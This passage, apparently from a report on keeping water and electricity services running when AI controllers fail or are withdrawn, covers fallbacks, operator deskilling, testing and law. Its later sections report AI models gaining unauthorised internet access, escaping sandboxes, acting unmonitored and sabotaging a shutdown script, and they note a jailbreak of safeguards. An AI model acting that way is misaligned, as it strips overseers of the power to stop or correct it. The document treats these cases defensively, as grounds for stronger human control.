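| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW, and voltage rose |
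| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |

The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. Each plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

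Spain's rules left a gap of at most 5 kilovolts between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The rules sometimes allowed 435 kilovolts on the main network, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Under the limit of 420 used elsewhere in Europe, the gap would have been 15 to 20. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that a significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the threshold for their connection. The panel couldn't explain some disconnections because the owners had no fault records.

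Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. *Shunt reactors* are large coils that absorb reactive power, and about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and ENTSO-E found there wasn't enough time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage too low. Conventional generators also did less to lower the voltage than they should have.

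Automatic systems disconnected customers as designed, but their designers had planned for a power shortage and falling frequency. Cutting demand does not fix excessive voltage and can raise it further. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe either. A grid that is well prepared for the frequency example above can still have no defence against a different fault.

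The panel recommended controlling the reactors automatically and having solar and wind plants respond directly to voltage. Both changes move work to machines because people were too slow, but neither requires AI. A simple local controller can connect a reactor when the voltage passes a limit, and it would keep working if an AI that normally planned the voltage failed.

#### Fallbacks for a fleet of small devices

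An AI that runs thousands of batteries or solar plants could cause a similar cascade when it fails. Suppose one company's AI controls 100,000 home batteries, each supplying 5 kilowatts to the grid. If they all stop when they lose contact with the AI, the grid loses 500 MW at once, half the loss in the frequency example.

Each battery should instead keep following its last schedule for a short time, respond to local voltage and frequency, and then stop after a random delay. If the delays are spread over ten minutes, the grid loses about 50 MW a minute, which AGC can usually replace. Batteries should also return to AI control after random delays. Grid operators should test these settings before connecting the fleet, since the panel found that the settings at many Spanish plants did not match the rules.

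### Where grid operators use AI

Much of the AI that grid operators have described publicly is used for forecasting or advice. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electricity demand and serves more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools already in use. One forecasts how full batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will use. The other checks the electricity market for unusual prices.

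ERCOT sees a larger role for machine learning in the future, including advice to operators during emergencies and better choices about which power stations to run. It is more cautious about language models because of problems including their lack of safety guardrails, limited training on power systems and poor grasp of physical principles. It sees them as supporting tools under expert oversight.

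In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator planned to test Genie, a generative AI product that reads equipment outage reports and helps staff to analyse them. This is office work closely related to control-room operations. If the software stops, staff can read the reports themselves, though a missed outage could still lead to a wrong security study.

These examples date from 2025 and do not cover the whole industry. Companies that run batteries or solar farms may give AI more direct control than grid operators do. In the Texan and Californian examples, however, AI works at the slower layers, where a person or an older program can take over. The Iberian investigation that ended in March 2026 recommended mostly conventional automation.

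A forecast can act as a controller if dispatch follows it automatically. If an AI predicts 2 GW too much solar power for the evening, the dispatch program may leave too few power stations running. The fallback should be a simpler forecast with a larger reserve. The operator should switch to it when the AI's recent errors exceed a set limit, rather than wait for the AI to stop working.

### Does running closer to the limits leave room for a fallback?

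One reason to use AI on a grid is to get more out of existing lines and power stations, because better forecasts and faster decisions allow smaller safety margins. But those margins also give operators time to recover when the AI fails.

Suppose two parallel lines carry power to a city. Each can carry 1,000 MW continuously, or 1,200 MW for 15 minutes before it overheats. If one disconnects, the other must carry the full load, so without fast control the N − 1 rule limits the pair to a combined 1,000 MW. An AI that can reliably remove 200 MW from the surviving line within 15 minutes lets the operator send 1,200 MW.

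If the AI fails and staff need 40 minutes to make the same reduction by hand, 1,200 MW is no longer safe, even though each line is carrying only 600 MW and nothing looks wrong. The vaccine store had the same problem when its temperature was steady but too close to its limit. Staff have to start reducing the flow as soon as the AI fails, without waiting for a line to fail.

The exposure may be acceptable. If one of the two lines fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the chance of a failure during those 40 minutes is about 0.07%. But a storm that cuts the AI's data link may also bring down a line, so the operator should return to 1,000 MW before severe weather arrives.

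Smaller reserves create a similar problem. If AI forecasts let an operator hold 300 MW less in reserve, the operator needs that 300 MW back when the AI fails. A gas turbine that can start in 15 minutes could provide it, but a large coal-fired station that has gone cold usually takes many hours to start. The operator can safely hold less in reserve only if replacement capacity can come online before the AI's last forecast becomes unreliable.

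Running closer to the limits can therefore leave room for a fallback, but only if someone reserves it. Spain's voltage limit left little or no room, and even a perfect replacement controller would have had only seconds to act. An operator should let an AI use only as much extra capacity as staff and conventional equipment could free up in time without the AI. The operator should measure that amount in a timed drill and have a conventional program enforce it, because an AI that achieves savings by using the margin will tend to use all of it.

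## Keeping people able to run the service without the AI

If an AI controller and its automatic fallback both fail, people have to run the service by hand. Automation makes this harder because it leaves staff with little practice at controlling the plant. Evidence from airline pilots suggests that people keep their physical skills fairly well but get worse at working out what is happening and what to do next. A company can reliably find out whether its staff can cope only by switching the AI off and timing them.

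### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which often includes emergencies. She cited 1974 studies in which experienced process-plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target. Because skills fade without use, an expert who has only watched the plant for years may control it like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than routine operation.

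Learning the plant's current condition also takes time. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Somebody who takes over suddenly from an AI has no chance to do this beforehand, so the company should add that time to the recovery time. If users can manage for only 20 minutes without a function, even a person already in the building may be too slow.

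Asking staff to watch the AI doesn't keep them ready to take over. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Having them write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A good controller can also hide a growing fault. For example, an AI might gradually speed up a pump to make up for a leak, and the pressure would look normal until the pump reached its maximum speed.

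Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and did not measure how fast skills fade. Later research supports only part of her argument.

### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, flew with different amounts of automation, and about every two minutes an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight.

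The 16 pilots' physical flying skills held up well. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot on and 15% of the time with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance off, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two said they ever practised flying with both off.

The pilots did much worse when navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, three descended below the minimum height, and only one completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted.

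The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such failures. When the altimeter was faulty, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised such failures did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

In one study, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. But this correlation doesn't show that inattention caused the errors, or that automation caused the inattention. The study had no comparison group that flew without automation and no earlier test of the same pilots. The copilot also withheld advice that a real copilot would give.

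The general pattern probably applies to plants. Operators can easily remember how to open a valve by hand, but choosing a chemical dose for a muddy river is more like navigation and harder to remember. The error rates do not apply, because waterworks operators usually have more time to think than pilots do during a landing.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on some days and off others, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

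| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI made the doctors less motivated and focused when it was off.

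The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so hurried examinations may explain part of the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

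Other evidence is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls one study "reassuring". The study ran at one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms.

The Polish result matters most for plants where an AI screens readings or camera images before staff see them. It is weaker evidence about running a pumping station by hand, because the AI only marked spots and the doctors still did everything else. But it suggests that regular time without the AI may not be enough to maintain skills, since the doctors did nearly half of their later examinations without it and their results still got worse. A company should therefore check how well its staff work manually, as well as how many hours they do.

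### Plant and grid operators

There seems to be no comparable study of water or grid operators before and after they began working with AI. The 1974 research compared experts with novices, so it shows what skill looks like but not how quickly people lose it. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills, but gives no measurements. The North American control-room failures described earlier cut off no customers, but most were short and the grid's local automatic controls kept working.

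The pilots and doctors had also learned their jobs thoroughly before they depended on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if initial training gets weaker. Bainbridge worried about something similar in 1983, when former manual operators still supervised many automated plants. An operator who joins a plant after the AI arrives may have no manual skills, and needs to learn to run the plant before learning to supervise the AI.

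### Running for weeks without outside help

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks utilities to prepare for a crisis in which attackers are already in their control networks and the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unavailable. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* reports that utilities should plan for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated" and practise replacing systems or moving to manual operation in case isolation fails. An AI that runs in a supplier's cloud would be unavailable as soon as the utility was isolated.

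In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, published more detailed advice with CISA and other partners. The agency considers physically separating vital systems from all other networks the most effective way to protect them, but expects this to cause a switch to manual processes.

Some utilities had to operate by hand that same summer. In late July, attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and disrupted operations at some of them, though Minnesota officials said the drinking water remained safe. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, the attackers changed passwords on local controllers and locked operators out. CISA said such attacks had led to boil-water notices and forced some utilities into "sustained manual operations".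 These attacks show that utilities need a manual fallback, but they don't show how well staff ran the systems by hand.

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, describes simulated attacks that CISA ran on two organisations. CISA's testers got into both, but the water organisation quickly isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. The exercises tested detection and isolation, so a plant could pass even if nobody there could run the pumps by hand.

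### What a manual fallback needs

A manual fallback needs enough people on every shift, including nights and holidays, who have recently run that particular site by hand. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Practice every three months is therefore a reasonable starting point, which the company can adjust once it has its own results.

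Staff also need local controls that work without the network. The attacks on water utilities show that a touchscreen on a local controller isn't enough, because an attacker may lock the controller itself. Essential pumps and valves need hand switches, with gauges wired directly to the equipment. CISA also advises utilities to keep verified backups of their controllers' programs.

Staff need current drawings and set-points that they can read when the computers are down. An AI may change set-points many times a day, so values recorded when the plant opened could be years out of date. The company can print the latest safe values every day and keep a cautious set for each season. CI Fortify also tells companies to look for recovery steps that depend on a licensing server, since software that needs one may not open during an outage.

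Finally, whoever takes over needs to know what the AI was doing. One page could list its commands from the last hour, its current targets and any equipment it was working around. In the example of the leaking main, the page would show that the pump had been speeding up all week. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The page should come from that log, because a language model's explanation of its own actions can be fluent but false. The log also has to be on a local machine that keeps working when the AI is unavailable.

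### Ten sites and two supervisors

Suppose a water company has ten sites, each run by an AI. Two supervisors watch all ten sites from a control room, but running the sites manually takes one person at each.

| Sites needing manual operation | Supervisors left in the control room | Sites with nobody to run them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

The arrangement looks adequate if sites fail independently. If each site needed manual operation on 1 day in 100, three or more would need it on the same day only about once in 24 years. But if the sites share an AI supplier, one faulty update could disable all ten. Baseline controllers would help, unless the update or an attack disabled them too.

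Covering a long outage takes many more people. A week has 168 hours, and one person works about 34 of them after leave, sickness and training, so it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock. The company therefore employs ten supervisors to keep two on duty. It would need 55 people to fill one post at each of ten sites and one in the control room.

In an emergency, the ten supervisors could work 12-hour shifts and fill five posts for a few days. That might be enough if the company ranks its sites beforehand:

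- Four sites can close for now, because stored water covers their customers.
- Three can run on fixed settings, with one travelling operator who visits each every few hours.
- Three need an operator all the time.

With one person in the control room, this takes exactly five people per shift and leaves no cover for illness. Only two supervisors are on duty when the failure begins, so they need to know which sites to visit first. If the stored water runs out before the AI is back, the company will need more people. It could train maintenance and laboratory staff or borrow operators from its neighbours, but the neighbours may have the same problem, as in Minnesota. The cheapest precaution is to make the supplier update one site at a time.

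### How to test the fallback

Matthew Rogers, an industrial control expert at CISA, said in September 2026 that short, isolated tests can make a plan seem to work, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He added that "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know". But essential services run continuously, and Thapa and colleagues list short testing windows among their usual constraints. A company therefore needs several kinds of test:

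| Test | Pass | Fail | Risk that the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drill with the AI off:** staff run a site for several hours | Supply and quality stay within limits without the AI, its screens or its supplier | A reading leaves its limits, or staff turn the AI back on for help | A real fault may occur while the plant has one less layer of control |
| **Unannounced fault injection:** a trainer feeds in a false reading | Staff check a second instrument, identify the fault and respond in time | Staff miss the fault, or notice it but still follow the false reading | Staff may make a harmful change, or later dismiss a real alarm as a test |
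| **Timed handover:** staff take over without warning | The plant is stable under manual control before the buffer time, less the safety margin, runs out | Staff take too long, or succeed only when one expert is on duty | The transfer may disturb the process |
| **Scheduled manual shift:** each operator regularly runs the site by hand | Everyone takes a turn, and results match or improve on earlier manual shifts | Some people never take a turn, or results get worse | Manual control may be less precise for the whole shift |

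Staff should have to do more than notice a fault to pass. All 16 pilots in Casner's study noticed the faulty altimeter, but most still strayed from their altitude. The trainer should also vary the faults so that staff practise diagnosis instead of memorising a few answers.

To limit the risk of testing, the company should keep independent safety trips on and have a second qualified person, who knows about the test, ready to stop it. It should run live tests only in mild weather and with full tanks, and should start fault injection on a simulator.

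Switching off the AI at all ten sites at once would be the most realistic test, but also the most dangerous. A safer first step is to leave it running, call out the staff without warning and time how long they take to reach their sites. This tests whether enough people answer the phone, which may be the weakest part of the plan.

Passing a few handovers is weak evidence that a crew is ready, because a crew that succeeds only 60% of the time still has an 8% chance of passing five in a row. Recording how long each handover took is more informative, since a crew that needs 50 minutes of a 60-minute limit has little time to spare.

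### Does practice make the service less safe?

If the AI runs the plant better than people do, the service gets a little worse during every hour of manual practice. For example, after the AI was introduced, the Polish doctors found adenomas more often when they used it than when they didn't.

Practice can still be worthwhile, as an invented example shows. Suppose that manual operation causes 2 more units of harm per 1,000 hours than the AI does, and that staff practise it for 4 hours a month. The 48 hours of practice a year then cause 48 × 2/1,000, or about 0.1, extra units of harm. If an AI failure causes 5 units of harm with unpractised staff and 1 unit with practised staff, practice prevents 4 units per failure. Practice therefore reduces total harm if the AI fails more often than about once in 40 years.

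If manual operation were ten times as costly, practice would be worthwhile only if the AI failed more than about once every four years. The company should then move most of the practice to a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. Bainbridge thought even a very primitive simulator could teach a plant's basic behaviour, although learning fast reactions requires a realistic one. Simulators are good for practising the diagnostic skills that Casner's pilots lacked, but staff still need some time on the real equipment to find problems such as a seized valve or a missing key.

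For some functions, people will be too slow or too inaccurate however much they practise. Such a function should shut down automatically if stopping it is safe. Otherwise it needs a second automatic controller. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge argued that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

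## Withdrawing an AI controller on purpose

An operator, a supplier or a government may withdraw an AI controller that still works. The service should be able to continue after losing the AI, because nobody can safely switch off an AI that a plant can't run without. The design doesn't need to keep the AI running when people try to remove it.

### What notice changes

When an AI fails, staff first have to notice. When somebody withdraws it with notice, staff know the time in advance and can start the handover while the AI is still running the plant. Let N be the notice, H the time to hand over and restart, B the buffer time and M the safety margin. The service continues without a gap if

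B + N > H + M.

If the handover takes 8 hours and the margin is 1 hour, the earlier town with 6 hours of stored water fails this test when the AI controller is withdrawn without notice. It passes with 4 hours' notice.

The formula assumes that the AI can be trusted until it is withdrawn. An operator who removes an AI because it may be compromised cannot make use of a notice period, since the AI would still control the plant during it. A fallback that copes with a short outage may also be inadequate if the supplier withdraws the AI permanently.

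Operators can choose their own withdrawal date. Suppliers usually announce a model's retirement weeks or months ahead, and a contract can require them to. But a contract with a supplier does not bind a government, and in June 2026 a US government order took effect without notice.

### Models that became unavailable in 2026

Anthropic released two closely related models on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received an export-control order. The order barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all its customers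 because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day, though customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) gives the length of the suspension as 19 days.

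When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a stricter classifier (a smaller AI that screens requests) and acknowledged that it would block more harmless coding and debugging work. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notification. In a plant, this switch would amount to changing controllers in the middle of a job, so an operator should test a restored model as if it were new.

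OpenAI's pauses differed in that they stopped the company's own work. In August, it paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks. It also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. A plant could similarly restore an AI one function at a time.

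In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

None of these suspensions is publicly reported to have interrupted a water, medicine or electricity supply. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, hardly long enough for a utility to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. OpenAI's pauses caused delays and costs in its own research. The same order against a model that had run waterworks for three years would be a much harder test of whether supply could continue.

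Anthropic has since proposed scoring the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, on four criteria: how much capability the technique unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria for judging the danger of leaving a model on, but they don't cover the danger of turning it off, which a government would also need to know before ordering an immediate withdrawal.

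### Why the AI should be easy to remove

An engineer asked to make a service fail-operational may try to make the AI itself impossible to stop, for example by running it in three data centres, restarting it automatically after a crash and giving it spare passwords in case one expires. These features protect the service against faults, but they also make the AI harder to withdraw on purpose. A watchdog timer that restarts a crashed controller will also restart one that staff have deliberately switched off.

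The redundancy should therefore be built into the service. An AI can have backup copies only if operators have a list of all of them and can disable automatic restart. Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for an AI with deliberately limited permissions and connections, human approval for important actions, and a way to roll back its changes. An AI deployed this way is easier to remove because staff know in advance everything it can affect.

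Dependence weakens the off-switch even when the switch works perfectly. In the earlier example of a pump that might burst a main, a harmful command did 200 units of harm. The break-even probability rises as the fallback gets worse:

| Fallback | Harm of removing the AI | Probability of a harmful command that justifies removal |
|---|---|---|
| Practised and recently tested | 10 | 5% |
| Neglected for several years | 50 | 25% |
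| Almost none | 150 | 75% |

An operator with a good fallback needs only a reasonable suspicion to remove the AI, but one with almost no fallback should rationally leave it running until it is probably about to cause a disaster. An operator can lose the ability to switch the AI off safely without anyone deciding to give it up. Experienced staff retire, the baseline controller keeps its old settings, and the plant starts running closer to its limits because the AI can manage it.

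Dependence may also affect how an AI ought to behave. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot that is unsure whether its next action will help or harm the person it serves. If the person judges well, the robot does best by letting them switch it off, because they will do so only when the action is harmful. But the model assigns switching off a value of zero. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100. Its average value is −1, and a harmless off-switch raises that to 9, a gain of 10. If switching off does 50 units of harm, the gain falls to 5, and at 100 units it disappears. So even an AI designed to defer to people has less reason to do so when the plant it controls depends on it.

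#### When removal is the greater danger

This argument reverses when the AI is very reliable. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and each handover of its plant to out-of-practice staff has a 1% chance of causing one. One removal is then about as dangerous as leaving the AI in control for ten years. An off-switch that anybody can use also makes mistakes and sabotage more likely. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 order is right, a minor finding led to 19 days of disruption.

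This is a good argument against removing a reliable AI on a vague suspicion, but a poor one for letting the fallback decay. An AI's record comes from normal operation, so it is a poor guide to how the AI will behave after an attacker has altered it or its supplier has updated it. Practice could also reduce the 1%. And the operator may have no choice about withdrawing the AI, since a supplier can go bankrupt and a government can withdraw a model however well it has performed.

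The risk of misuse is manageable if the switch hands control to a tested fallback. Any trained operator should be able to move one site to its baseline controller, because a mistake there would do little harm. Removing the AI from every site at once should require two people, unless the AI is compromised and waiting for a second person would be worse than letting one act alone.

### Removing an AI that still works

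A planned removal can be slow. While the AI still works, the operator tests whether the plant can run without it.

| Step | Check before the next step | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the fallback in parallel, without letting its commands reach the equipment | For a week, including the busiest hours, its commands look safe to an engineer | Adjust the fallback while the AI stays in control |
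| 2. Transfer one function | The equipment obeys the fallback and ignores the AI | Return the function to the AI |
| 3. Confirm stability, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next function | Readings stay within limits for a full day without help from the AI | Return the function to the AI and find the cause |
| 4. Cut the AI's access | The AI can't change any setting, even after a restart | Find the remaining account or connection |
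| 5. Keep a way to undo the removal | Two named people can restore the AI until a fixed date | Repair the way back before dismantling anything |

The first function to transfer should be the one with the longest buffer time, so that a mistake does little harm. At a waterworks, that might be the intake from the river, and pumping to customers should come last.

Transferring one function at a time makes it easier to find the cause of any trouble, but two controllers share the plant during the handover. Suppose the fallback takes over the coagulant and sets a higher dose than the AI did. The water clears, so the AI, which still controls the filters, increases the flow. The fallback then raises the dose again. Each change is reasonable on its own, but together they could overload the filters. Locking the AI's remaining targets before the first transfer prevents this.

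Withdrawing the controller from the six functions in the earlier waterworks table takes 13 days, with a week of parallel running and a day to transfer each function. An operator with less notice should shorten the parallel run first, provided that staff have recently run the plant on its fallback. Staff who practise this every month have already done most of the parallel run.

Staff should cut the AI's access near the end of the withdrawal, because until then they may need to return control to it if the handover fails. They should cancel its accounts and keys, close its network connections, and turn off automatic restarts. They should then try to send a harmless command through its old route, because an old maintenance account may still work.

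Humans must control how a withdrawal is reversed. If an operator is removing an AI to save money, keeping a copy of it and its settings for a few months is a reasonable safeguard. If the AI runs in a supplier's cloud, there may be no copy to keep, and the operator should ask the supplier how long it would take to restore the service. If the operator no longer trusts the AI and the transfer fails, the operator must go back to the last safe settings or to manual operation.

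### Removing an AI that may be compromised

If an attacker may control the AI, or the AI may be pursuing some aim of its own, the order changes. Cutting its access comes first:

1. Block the AI's commands at the local controllers, for every function at once and without warning it.
2. Put each function on its baseline controller, using targets that the AI could not edit. Stop any function that has no baseline controller and passes the buffer-time test.
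3. Read gauges that the AI could not alter. Compare settings, alarm limits and control programs with verified copies.
4. Cancel its accounts and keys, and search for other copies, scheduled tasks and connections.
5. Keep its records for investigators, and keep the AI disconnected.

The AI controller does not run in parallel with its replacement, because it could take advantage of the extra time. Staff should not rely on the AI's account of what it was doing, which may be false.

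The AI's logs may also be incomplete. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents inside OpenAI could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Plant staff should therefore trust an independent pressure gauge over a log that shows no unusual commands.

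Cutting one connection may not isolate an AI controller. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it instructed teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune, weaknesses let the agents escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI did not find an internet route that the agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, but a plant usually has fewer security engineers than OpenAI. Unplugging a network cable is a more dependable first step than changing a software setting.

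An AI system can interfere with its own shutdown even when no attacker is involved. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems and told it to allow itself to be shut down if a shutdown script ran. The model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The test was artificial and o3 is now an old model, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often a current controller would do the same. The result is still a good reason to design a removal procedure that doesn't rely on the AI's cooperation.

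Under Carlucci and colleagues' definition, people have lost control of an AI if they can't reliably halt or reverse its changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. After its August pause, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing by default is right for research, but this process can take an hour. The small tank in the pump example could supply its customers for only that long, and an hour is far too long for anything that controls grid frequency. Those functions need an automatic cut-off.

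Moving every function at once disturbs the plant more than the slow sequence does, and equipment may trip. The operator accepts this because a compromised AI that keeps one function can use it to disturb the others. If a function can't stop and has no baseline controller, staff must leave the AI in place with the narrowest possible command limits while somebody travels to the site. This is a strong reason never to give an AI such a function.

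### What the law requires

In early 2025, Montana came close to writing much of this into law. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and to test and annually review a policy with a fallback for continuing operations without the AI.

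The governor signed a much weaker version on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes the amendment that removed the shutdown requirement. The text now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The operator must develop the policy "after deploying the system", but the law sets no deadline and doesn't require any testing.

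The final act also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. It does not define "consequential decision". It excludes software that gives information or recommendations in natural language under an acceptable-use policy, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that advises a grid operator.

A less obvious change may matter more in the long run. The act mainly protects the private use of computers, which the state may restrict only for a compelling reason. The first draft listed the ability to shut down an infrastructure AI and restore human control as such a reason. The version that the Montana Legislature passed replaced this with making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, but a future Montana rule requiring an off-switch would lack the act's explicit support.

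California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in the text held by AGORA, required developers of the largest models to have the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" in place before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers also had to consider, "as appropriate", whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

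Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so none of this became law. Even if it had, a waterworks would have gained little direct protection. The clause did not require notice to customers or a fallback on their side, and a developer can't weigh the effect on a waterworks if it doesn't know the waterworks uses its model. Operators of essential services should tell their AI suppliers what depends on the model, whether or not a law requires it.

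The EU's AI Act has three relevant provisions for high-risk systems:

- **Stopping.** Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the AI interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.
- **Backup.** European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults. It adds that redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", which permits a fallback without demanding one.
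- **Suspension.** Under European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations using an AI must suspend it if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions. They must also inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

Under these provisions, an operator may have to suspend its AI, and the article makes no exception for a plant that has no other controller. But the AI Act does not clearly require the operator to have another controller ready. Putting the AI into a "safe state" also does not guarantee that the pumps it controlled are safe.

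These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

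The rules may never cover many AI controllers. The AI must be a "safety component", and under the Commission's draft guidelines, its user must be an organisation that the state has formally designated as critical. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that systems intended solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation are not safety components, and that the supplier determines the intended purpose. An AI intended to cut a waterworks' chemical bill could therefore fall outside the rules, even though too low a dose would make people ill.

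In *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as an example of a high-risk system. It does not classify a system that forecasts grid imbalances as high-risk, although it accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability.

| Text | Power to stop the AI | Tested fallback | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana bill as introduced | Required of the operator | Required | Weakened before it passed |
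| Montana act | Not required | Not required | In force since April 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Required of the developer | Not required | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required in the design | Optional | Applies to infrastructure from December 2027 |

The first Montana draft was the best of the four for an essential service, because it combined the power to stop the AI with a tested way of continuing without it. A regulator could still put the draft's three requirements into a water or electricity licence almost unchanged, but should replace "a reasonable amount of time" with a numerical limit based on the service's buffer time.

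### When many services lose the same AI

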